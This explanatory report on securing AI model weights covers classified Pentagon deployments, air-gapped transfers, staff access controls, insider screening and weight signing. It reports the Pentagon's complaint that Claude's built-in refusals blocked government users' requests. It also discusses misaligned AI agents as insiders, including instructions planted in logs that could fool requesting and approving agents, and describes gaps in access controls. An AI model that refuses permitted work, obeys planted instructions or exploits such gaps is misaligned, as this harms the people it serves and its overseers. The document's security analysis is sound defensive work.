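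In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude. OpenAI had announced its own agreement for classified networks a few days earlier.

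By September 10, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting system, had already switched to ChatGPT and Grok.

| Model | Where it runs | Position in late 2026 |
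|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | Microsoft's top-secret cloud | No reported withdrawal; current version not public |
| OpenAI's o3 | Venado | Venado still in use in August; current model not public |
| Claude | Amazon's classified regions, partly through Palantir | Almost gone from the Pentagon's classified work by September |
| ChatGPT and Grok | Maven | In use |
| Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal | In use for unclassified work |

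The last row describes an unclassified deployment. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on August 31, but the platform's military version of ChatGPT handles only "controlled unclassified information" (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). Google sells Gemini for air-gapped sites through Google Distributed Cloud.

Intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, may still use Claude. A federal judge blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic in August, and the designation that remains in force applies to the Pentagon's own systems.

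### Impact Levels and top secret

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level (IL) based on how sensitive the information in them is. IL5 is the highest level for unclassified information, and IL6 covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret clouds follow separate rules, set mainly by the intelligence agencies.

| Level | Buildings | Networks | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL5 | On US soil or Pentagon property, with hardware separate from that of non-government customers | The Pentagon's unclassified network, through monitored gateways | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents who have passed background checks |
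| IL6 | Facilities approved for classified work, with hardware separate from all unclassified systems | SIPRNet, the military's Secret network | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance |
| Top secret | Usually rooms built to intelligence standards, with alarms, controlled entry and limits on electronic devices and stray signals | JWICS, the top-secret network, or a smaller isolated one | US citizens with a top-secret clearance, often with extra approvals and a polygraph test |

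The biggest change for weight security comes between IL5 and IL6. An IL5 service still connects to the internet through gateways, and its staff don't need clearances. For years, Microsoft used American escorts so that foreign engineers could help maintain defense systems. At IL6, the operator needs separate hosts, networks and staff.

An IL6 cloud can still be reached over SIPRNet, which connects military sites around the world and has hundreds of thousands of users. The air gap separates that network from the internet, so someone at a distant base can send the model a request, but someone on the internet can't.

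It took Anthropic 18 months of vetting to obtain a top-secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. The government approved Claude for IL4 and IL5 work separately, in June 2025.

### Moving weights across an air gap

A developer can't push a new model to an air-gapped site over the internet. Exact procedures for frontier models aren't public, but a careful transfer would go roughly like this:

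1. The developer gathers the weights, the serving program and every software library it needs, because the hosts can't download a missing one later. It fingerprints each file, signs the list of fingerprints and encrypts the files.
2. Two employees copy everything to new drives, record the serial numbers and seal the drives in tamper-evident containers.
3. Couriers carry the drives, and each person who takes custody signs for them.
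4. Staff at the destination connect the drives to an isolated computer and scan them for malicious software.
5. They check the developer's signature using a public key that arrived by another route, then compare every file with the signed list.
6. An authorized transfer officer copies the files to the classified network, either from the drives or over a one-way link.
7. Staff register the new copy and lock up or destroy the drives.

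Copying the weights takes little of the total time. Reading a terabyte and checking its fingerprints takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, while approvals and testing can take weeks.

A scanner can't inspect encrypted weights, but if the developer hands over the key for a scan before the transfer, a computer outside the classified network will hold readable weights. A safer order is to check the signature, move the encrypted file across, and then decrypt and scan it in a quarantined part of the classified network. The scan can confirm only that the file has the expected format and contains no known malware. It can't detect whether someone trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.

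A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. At 10 gigabits per second, it could deliver a terabyte in about 13 minutes. It has no return path, so nobody can use it to steal the weights, but the developer can't use it to receive logs either. The receiver also can't report missing data, so the sender has to transmit extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

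The developer also can't expect to get a drive back once staff connect it to a classified system, because they normally have to treat it as classified from then on. The developer has to rely on the staff's word that the drive was destroyed or locked away.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* gives the best public account of a delivery of model weights. In May 2025, OpenAI brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the briefcases were needed for security rather than capacity. Guards and locks protect against robbery in transit, but Los Alamos would need a cryptographic signature to detect an alteration made before the drives left OpenAI. Vox doesn't mention encryption, signatures or what happened to the drives.

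The briefcases may not have carried the weights into a classified network. According to Vox, Venado was first available for a wide range of scientific research and moved to a secure network in August, three months after the weights arrived. Los Alamos dates the move only to "earlier this year". If Vox is right, the weights were first loaded onto a closed but unclassified machine, and staff later either moved the whole machine to the classified network or reloaded the model there.

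Isolating Venado also cut off several research projects that had been using it. Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work.

Venado is small next to a commercial fleet. It has 2,560 chips that each combine a CPU with a GPU. At 16 GPUs per replica, the whole machine could run 160 replicas, or 1% of the 16,000 in the middle estimate for a large developer.

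### What isolation protects

An air gap stops most of the attacks that commercial fleets face every day. A stolen cloud password can't be used from abroad, and only people who can already reach the classified network can exploit flaws like the ones in Triton. Guards and entry controls also make it harder to attach an interposer to a server, which matters because current TEEs don't withstand such attacks.

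Clearances reduce the risk from insiders but don't remove it. Harold Martin, a contractor at the National Security Agency, held a top-secret clearance while taking secret material home for about 20 years. When the FBI arrested him in 2016, he had some 50 terabytes of data, as much as 50 copies of a one-terabyte model. The size of a weights file therefore does little to stop someone who can carry drives out of the building.

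Malware can also arrive with legitimate deliveries. In 2008 an infected flash drive at a US base in the Middle East spread malware to classified military networks. Each update to a model or its serving program is another delivery, so updating often keeps a site current but gives malware more chances to cross the air gap.

The larger limitation is that an air gap protects only the copy behind it, and a thief can steal the same weights from another copy. OpenAI served o3 to the public from its commercial fleet while Los Alamos ran it at a secured site. In the earlier exposure example, three trust domains, each with a 1% annual risk, and a 5% risk from a shared cause gave a 7.8% chance of losing the weights in a year. Adding a classified domain with a hypothetical 0.5% risk raises this to 8.3%. Better security in that domain could reduce the increase, but not the original 7.8%.

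Special government models are a partial exception because the public fleet doesn't hold them. But Anthropic trains Claude Gov and presumably keeps the original weights on its own systems, and recent security reviews put the company at or just below SL3. A foreign state seeking the military's version might find it easier to break into Anthropic than into a top-secret cloud.

### What the developer can no longer do

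On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful requests as they arrive and sometimes block them, but Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't change what the model does, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is purely contractual, since the company can't enforce it technically or directly see how the military uses the model.

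Unless the operator shares its records, a developer also can't check for theft by comparing its registry of copies with the site's storage or key logs, or by looking for unusual transfers. The developer's cleared employees could inspect these records on site, but they would need the operator's permission and might not be allowed to tell their colleagues what they found.

Fixes also reach air-gapped sites late. If a patch takes two days to reach the commercial fleet and 30 to reach an air-gapped site, the flaw stays open there for four more weeks, though only authorized users and intruders already inside can exploit it. Attestation is subject to the same delay. A key service checks whether a chipmaker has revoked a key or found a flaw in some firmware, but at an air-gapped site it can check only against lists that someone has carried in. With monthly deliveries, a machine with a known weakness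 could pass attestation for up to a month.

Delays also leave users with older models. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Los Alamos announced the model's classified use more than four months later. GPT-5 had been out for three weeks by then, though the laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The delay has some benefit for the developer, because the theft of an older model is a smaller loss.

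One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, such as not being able to use it inside an email inbox. These restrictions probably explain more of the difference than the age of the models does.

Withdrawing a model is hardest because the developer can't reach the hosts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it preferred another supplier. Although both sides were willing to part, the move was unfinished more than six months after the designation. Michael's 90% figure counts work that has moved to other models, so it doesn't show whether anyone has erased the weights.

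### Who answers for a theft

The operator of the machines would have to detect a theft of the weights and start the investigation. In the classified clouds, the operator is Amazon or Microsoft. Venado, at Los Alamos, belongs to the Department of Energy, and a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the department. The developer would depend on these organizations to learn of the theft.

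Federal rules require companies with clearances to report any loss of classified information to the government. A commercial model's weights are a trade secret, and running them on a classified host doesn't make them classified, although a version trained further on classified data would be both. A developer therefore needs a contractual right to prompt notice of any loss of its weights, and cleared employees who can receive that notice.

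Punishing a thief would be simpler than compensating the developer. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorization can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year, and espionage carries far longer sentences. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property that the government must pay for if it takes them, but theft by a foreign spy isn't a taking by the government. To get compensation from the government, the developer would probably have to show that it broke a promise to protect the weights.

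Secrecy could then block the lawsuit. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft in which state secrets prevented a fair trial of the contractors' defense. The Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit, with no remedy for either. A developer whose weights were stolen from a top-secret cloud could face the same result and would probably bear most of the loss. Setting damages in the contract, payable without proof of how the theft happened, would reduce that risk if the government or cloud provider accepted the term.

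### The dispute over control

The Pentagon initially based its designation of Anthropic partly on the fear that the company could tamper with Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a March 2026 court filing, writing that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

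The government largely gave up this argument. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She struck down one of two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's public views.

The other designation rests on a different law, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He had already separated this danger from remote interference at the May hearing, where he suggested setting aside the kill switch because a concern remained that "the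 model is unpredictable", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Both courts can be right about the technology. A developer may have no access to a model on a classified network and still influence it through training, because learned refusals are stored in the weights. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

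How often such refusals happened on classified networks is unclear. Lin examined one episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals by the commercial model are weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves, because Claude Gov has fewer restrictions.

The Pentagon has sought more compliant models from other developers too. It asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to records Biddle (2026) obtained and reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. But when OpenAI announced its classified agreement, it described keeping more oversight than Anthropic had. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep cleared employees involved. If this works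 as described, OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic was to notice misuse or theft, but it is also better able to interfere.

Key leases, which a developer can refuse to renew, would create the same conflict. If leases expired after 30 minutes, like Google's, a cut cable could shut the model down during an operation, the kind of failure Katsas described. The government could prevent such interruptions by holding the renewal key itself, but the developer would then need the government's consent to withdraw its weights.

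## Microsoft's escorted engineers and staff access to production servers

The Pentagon's staffing rule for IL5 systems excludes most foreigners. For nearly a decade, Microsoft met it by having Americans enter commands that engineers in China had written, a practice ProPublica exposed in July 2025. These cloud systems held military data rather than model weights, but AI fleets also depend on engineers who maintain them remotely, and their owners must decide how to supervise that work.

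### How the escorts worked

An engineer in China would take a support ticket and meet a "digital escort" in the United States on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the job, such as a firewall update, and sent commands for the escort to paste into the government's system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable.

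One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. Federal guidelines for maintenance in government offices already called for escorts with a clearance and technical qualifications. Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to do the maintenance directly, but Microsoft's negotiator considered that too expensive.

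Microsoft replied that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review called Lockbox checked requests for safety. Fox News' *Espionage attempts by Iran and China uncovered* reports that Microsoft also said everyone with privileged access had to pass federally approved background checks. The engineers did lack direct access, but that offers little protection if the escorts can't understand the commands they type, because whoever writes the commands then effectively controls the machine. Logs can help investigators afterwards, but they don't stop a command from running.

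Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica found that the security plan the company submitted in 2025 didn't mention China or foreign engineers. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used the arrangement for spying or sabotage.

### What the Pentagon changed

Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems. In August 2025, Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code. The Pentagon later told ProPublica that it couldn't comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

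Hegseth had written that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems. A few weeks later, the department said that escorted engineers from some countries "may be deemed an acceptable risk", ProPublica reported. New rules in September adopted this more flexible position, limiting the work to people from "non-adversarial countries" and requiring escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Cloud providers also had to log the identities and countries of origin of both engineer and escort, and the commands they ran, according to ProPublica. The requirement for qualified escorts addresses the original weakness most directly, because an unqualified escort can't judge an engineer's work, whatever country the engineer is from.

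In December, Congress banned direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), the ban depends on citizenship and applies even when Americans supervise the access. According to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), it covers people physically located in certain countries. The ban would therefore cover a Chinese citizen working in Seattle under GovWin's reading but not under Nextgov's.

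### Why a fleet needs people at all hours

Machines in large fleets fail constantly. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and GPU problems caused more than half of them. At that rate, the roughly one million accelerators behind 16,000 replicas would have about 280 GPU faults a day, or one every five minutes. This is a rough estimate, because serving strains chips differently from training. Software can route requests around most failed hosts, but someone has to handle the failures it doesn't recognize, and a technician has to replace the parts.

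Updates also get stuck partway, leaving some hosts on the old software and others on the new. DevOpsDays' *Agents in Action* lists stuck rollouts and capacity alerts among the routine work of a Google engineer on call. A much larger problem occurred on June 12, 2025, when a faulty quota check in Google Cloud caused a worldwide outage of more than three hours, according to Unleash's *Google to Engineers*.

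Companies often use a "follow-the-sun" rota, in which offices in different time zones take turns so that nobody regularly works at night. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk about Google's operations, assumed that a healthy rota needs 14 people across two sites. Two people are on call at a time, and each is on call for a third of the time, so each site needs six people plus one spare. By the same method, one site covering day and night would need 13 people, and three sites would need 21.

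Moving from one site to two adds only one person, but it can put half the team under the power of another country's courts, police and intelligence services. Export rules can also change who may do the work. Anthropic understood the June 2026 order as barring access by its own foreign employees, so a company relying on engineers in Zurich to cover nights in California could have lost most of that shift at once. A partial solution is to let engineers abroad restart hosts and redirect traffic without giving them any way to read the weights.

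### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Google developed a set of rules and tools called Zero Touch Prod to reduce people's direct access to production, the live systems that serve users. Every change must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through an emergency procedure that leaves a record.

The original case for it was partly about mistakes. Czapiński and Wolafka estimated that it could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered in scope, and that the savings would far exceed the cost of adopting it. They also calculated how the risk of mistakes grows with staff, which follows the same formula as exposure to theft. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has a 1.4% chance of at least one. With 100 services and 1,400 engineers, the chance is about 75%.

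The talk introduces the protections in stages. At first, engineers belong permanently to a group that can do anything to their service. Google then configures its control software to accept only programs built from reviewed code, which stops an engineer from running an unreviewed program that copies data. But the engineer can still shut the service down or return it to an old version with a known security flaw. Google therefore puts a program called a safe proxy between the engineer and the service, which requires a second person's approval before carrying out a dangerous command.

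Google's own description of its production security, from June 2024, gives more detail:

| Control | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary access | An engineer requests a role for a specific reason and usually loses it within a day | Misuse while the access lasts |
| Second-person approval | Another authorized person checks the reason, which for sensitive services must refer to a current emergency | A careless or complicit approver |
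| Prepared commands | The proxy accepts a fixed set of commands and can limit how often they run | Harmful uses of permitted commands, and flaws in the proxy |
| No open shell for most staff | Engineers can't log in and type whatever they like | The few low-level teams that still can, with approval |
| Recorded sessions | The system keeps a full transcript of each emergency shell session | Theft that finishes before anyone reads the transcript |

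A shell is a command line where a user can run almost any program. Replacing the shell with prepared commands is probably the most useful of these controls for a host that holds weights. These commands can restart a replica, roll back software or redirect traffic without revealing the weights. In a conference talk, Beekley described a similar approach of ranking the possible ways to make a change and always using the one that gives people the least access.

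Google feeds shell commands into software that looks for malicious behavior, but it doesn't rely on this monitoring and acknowledges that such detection is reactive and that an attacker can evade it. Amazon's Mantle and NVIDIA's sealed virtual machine have no remote login, so engineers can't explore an unfamiliar fault on the affected host. They have to work from exported measurements or reproduce the fault elsewhere, which is one reason Google still lets development teams use shells on test machines.

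Google applies its strictest settings to its most critical services and to some others, including the system that manages its clusters. Other services have taken longer to adopt them. Google doesn't specify in its description which settings protect the hosts serving Gemini.

### An outage at 3 a.m.

Suppose an update stops every replica in one region at 3:00 a.m. San Francisco time. The company earns $1 million an hour from that region, and an engineer starts work at 3:05. These figures and the repair times are invented.

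| Response | Service returns | Revenue lost | What the engineer can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared command to undo the update | 3:15 | $250,000 | Only what the command allows |
| Open shell without approval | 3:25 | $417,000 | Potentially the weights |
| Open shell after a ten-minute wait for approval | 3:35 | $583,000 | Potentially the weights, but someone has checked the request |
| Same approval, requested while the engineer reads the logs | 3:25 | $417,000 | Same |

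A ten-minute wait for approval costs $167,000, unless the engineer has useful work to fill the time. The wait also counts toward the downtime allowed under the company's reliability target. A target of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year across the whole service. If the region handles a fifth of the traffic, the wait uses two of those minutes.

Skipping approval risks far more than one region's revenue, because an engineer with full control of a host could copy the weights to another internal machine within minutes.

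Temporary access limits how long a stolen password is useful. If all 14 people on a rota have permanent access, an intruder has 122,640 account-hours a year to exploit. If the team instead requests access for two hours in each of 30 incidents, the total is 60 account-hours, about 2,000 times less. Temporary access does little against a dishonest engineer, who can wait for an incident, or cause one, and then make a legitimate-looking request, so only the second person might stop them.

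At $1 million an hour, thirty ten-minute waits for approval would cost $5 million a year. If losing the weights would cost $1 billion, approval is worth that cost if it lowers the annual chance of theft by at least half a percentage point. If prepared commands can handle 27 of the 30 incidents, the waits would cost only $500,000, and approval would need to lower the chance of theft by only 0.05 percentage points. A company should therefore invest in prepared commands before it considers weakening approval.

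Follow-the-sun rotas help here, because it's noon in Zurich when it's 3 a.m. in San Francisco, and a well-rested approver is more likely to notice a suspicious request. But the approver also needs to understand the system. Microsoft's escorts could refuse a command but often lacked the knowledge to judge it. Such an approver would cause as much delay as an expert and provide much less protection.

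### When the approval system is down

An outage can also disable the approval system, so companies need emergency ("break-glass") access. Czapiński and Wolafka describe responses to three kinds of failure. If the approval service is down, an engineer can give a reason and ask to act alone, which should probably alert the security team. If the proxy can't reach another system it needs, its operators can switch it to an emergency mode that stores the logs locally. If the proxy itself is down, the engineer requests temporary membership in the powerful groups that the proxy was meant to replace.

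An attacker could exploit this by disabling the approval service and waiting for engineers to switch to less secure methods. For its most critical services, Google requires another person's approval even in an emergency. The only exception is a lockout, when staff have lost all normal access. Google keeps the keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything people do with them.

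Google also reviews each use of temporary access to its most sensitive roles. Reviewers check that the request was valid and look for a tool that would make such access unnecessary next time. Over time, this can reduce the number of emergencies that require a person to access the machine. For hosts that hold model weights, a safer form of emergency access would let staff shut down, wipe and restart a machine without reading its memory. The host would then have to pass attestation before it received the weights again.

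### Screening and watching staff

AI companies are hiring more people to look for spies among their own staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that OpenAI's count rose from nine to 22 in a year.

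One OpenAI job advertisement asked for eight years of investigative experience, a US security clearance and skill with three kinds of monitoring software. The first kind collects logs from across the company, the second detects sensitive data leaving it, and the third flags people who start behaving unusually. The salary was $230,400 to $500,000, plus equity.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they joined. A background check at hiring can't detect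 pressure that begins later, though it might catch a false identity.

An employee with legitimate access can get around monitoring that looks for copied files. The former Google engineer Linwei Ding did so by copying text from internal files into a notes program, converting it to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. His conviction in 2026 was the US Justice Department's first for stealing confidential AI technology to benefit a foreign adversary, according to the law firm Steptoe. Ding took documents about chips and data centers, not weights, which are harder to move unnoticed.

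The most intrusive proposals concern life outside work. Huxiu reported that security officers advised examining employees' finances and social media, and even using polygraphs. US law has barred most private employers from requiring polygraph tests since 1988, with some exceptions. The tests also flag far too many innocent people. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of them would also flag nearly 1,600 loyal employees.

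Monitoring can discourage criticism as well as theft. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, people who suspect that their employer reads every message may be slower to report a security problem. Monitoring access to weights and production hosts is easier to justify than searching employees' private lives, because it covers fewer people and focuses on relevant conduct.

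Nationality is a more difficult question. Employees in China would struggle to refuse a demand from its security services, which can also pressure the families of people who have left. But an article in Just Security argues that treating every foreign researcher as a presumptive risk would push talent abroad, with China the main alternative destination. A nationality rule would also have missed Harold Martin, the American contractor who took home 50 terabytes of data. The stronger protection is to ensure that nobody, from any country, can copy weights by themselves. Companies then have less reason to exclude foreigners, though export law may still require it for some roles.

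### AI agents on call

Google has begun giving some of this work to AI. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that is the first to respond to alerts, investigates the cause and proposes a fix. It can fix minor incidents by itself, but a person must approve fixes for critical ones. A separate control program tests each action in a dry run and can send risky ones to a person. Agents have their own identities and no permanent access, and engineers can stop all of them with a "Red Button".

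AI-generated dashboards have cut the average time to contain the incidents they support by about 44%. On a 25-minute outage, that would save 11 minutes, slightly more than the ten minutes that approval takes. A company could therefore use AI to speed up diagnosis and still have a person approve access to the weights, without lengthening its outages.

Giving agents their own access creates a different insider problem. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models pose the same risks as human staff, and that existing insider-risk programs haven't adapted to them. Bribes and polygraphs don't work on agents, but an attacker might plant instructions in a log that an agent reads. Temporary access and prepared commands limit the damage whether the insider is a person or an agent. Second-person approval is less reliable if both agents are copies of the same model, because instructions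 that fool the requesting agent could also fool the approving one.

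## Checking that every server runs the right weights

An engineer, AI agent or intruder who can change a host may be able to alter its weights as well as copy them. An altered replica keeps answering requests, so the owner may not notice. Three accidents in Anthropic's fleet in 2025 were hard to find, and deliberate changes could be harder because someone may try to hide them.

### Three faults in Claude's fleet

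In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three separate faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarized:

| Cause | Models and dates | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| An error involving the context window (how much text a model can handle at once) sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 | Weaker answers |
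| A wrong setting on TPU servers caused errors during token generation | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Odd characters and broken code |
| A compiler bug disturbed the step that finds the likeliest next tokens on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | Poorer choices of words |

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the first fault was minor until August 29, when it began to affect more requests. In its worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

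Anthropic requires equivalent results from the three makes of chip that serve Claude. But each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Educative's *What went wrong with Claude?* reports that the odd characters, for example, never appeared on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults at first, and that the company found them only after many users complained. Willison (2025) highlighted two of the reasons: Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely changed, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

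Fleet-wide averages also hide faults that affect only some servers. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of test questions right but only 80% on faulty servers. If those servers handle 16% of requests, the fleet's average falls by 1.6 points, and engineers need about 1,400 questions before the drop is twice the random error. If the faulty servers handle 1% of requests, engineers need about 360,000. Testing each group of servers separately takes about 36 questions per group to reach the same threshold.

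Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places. InfoQ quoted a commenter who thought this relied too heavily on evaluations and was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. The criticism best fits the compiler bug, since a test of that single step could have caught it before release.

None of the three causes involved wrong weights. Every server could have passed a perfect check of its model file and still given bad answers. A company therefore needs to check both the weights and the computation that uses them.

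### Hashes and signed manifests

The usual way to check a file is to compute its hash, the fingerprint mentioned earlier. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A hash is only useful if the host knows which value to expect, so the developer lists the expected hashes in a manifest and signs it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends one signed manifest for the whole model, which includes settings and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as well as weights. If each part were signed separately, a host could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and still find every signature valid.

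The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers the complete list of a model's files and their hashes. The signature is stored in a separate file, so it works with any model format. A host first checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

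Hashing is fast enough to do routinely. Sigstore, the open-source signing project behind the format's main software, reports in *model transparency* that verifying a 14 GB model takes 1.8 seconds. At that speed, a terabyte would take a little over two minutes, or about 16 seconds if a replica covers eight hosts and each checks only its own eighth of the weights.

Signing makes the key a target, because anyone who steals it can sign altered weights. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends replacing long-lived keys with certificates that last just long enough to sign one model, and recording every signature in a log that nobody can rewrite. A dishonest insider might still sign a bad model, but anyone watching the log would see the signature. A public log would also reveal when a developer had a new model ready, so a company with secret models would probably run a private one, which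 Sigstore's software allows.

### A four-shard example

A hash tree lets a host check one piece of a split weight file, called a shard, without having the others. The developer hashes each shard, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains, and signs the root.

The following example replaces the hash function with simple arithmetic. Each shard's hash is a two-digit number, and two hashes x and y combine into the last two digits of 3x + 7y. Someone then alters shard 3.

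| Value | As signed | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 41 | 41 |
| Shard 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Shard 3 | 88 | 35 |
| Shard 4 | 62 | 62 |
| Shards 1 and 2 combined | 42 | 42 |
| Shards 3 and 4 combined | 98 | 39 |
| Root | 12 | 99 |

The root no longer matches, so the host rejects the file. To locate the damage, it checks the two combined values, finds that only the second is wrong, and then checks shards 3 and 4.

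A host that holds only shard 3 needs three numbers from outside: shard 4's hash (62), the combined hash of shards 1 and 2 (42), and the signed root (12). It hashes its own shard, combines the result with 62, combines that with 42, and checks that it gets 12. All the hosts can do this at the same time.

The savings grow with the number of pieces. A terabyte split into one-megabyte pieces has a million hashes, which take up 32 MB as a plain list. With a tree, a host can check any one piece using the signed root and 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. For a model split into a few hundred large files, though, the plain list is only a few kilobytes and works just as well.

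### Why one model has many valid hashes

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file, so two versions of the same model can have entirely different hashes. The earlier release example had six combinations of chip type and rounding. If a company stores each one both as four shards and as eight, it has 12 sets of valid hashes. Encrypting the files with different keys would add more, so the manifest should list hashes of the decrypted files.

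Hashing each tensor by name would remove the differences caused by sharding, because the tensors are the same however the company groups them into files. The OpenSSF software can't do this yet because it hashes only files and parts of files, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Rounding changes the weights themselves, so the rounded model needs new hashes under any method.

The company can connect these versions by signing a record of each conversion. Each record contains the hash of the input, the conversion program and its settings, the hash of the output, and the identity of the machine that ran it. An auditor can then start from the file on a host in Ireland and follow the records back to the training run. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release.

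*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed extending this chain from the training data to a signature on every answer. It was an individual draft that expired in October 2026, so it isn't a standard.

A signed record can be false, because the signature only establishes who made it. An intruder who controls a conversion host can alter the weights and then sign an accurate-looking record of the output. To defend against this, the company can have a second, separately managed host repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Converting a terabyte twice takes little compute, but the check works only if the program produces identical bytes each time.

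### On disk, after loading and an hour later

A replica can be running the wrong weights even when the weight file on its disk is correct, so checking the file's hash doesn't verify the weights in use.

| Moment | What the host compares | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File at rest | The stored file with the signed manifest | Changes made after the check |
| Weights as loaded | The bytes entering memory with the manifest, or the finished layout with a trusted reference | Changes made by the loader after it computes the hash |
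| An hour later | Accelerator memory with the hash recorded at loading | Changes that someone makes and reverses between checks |

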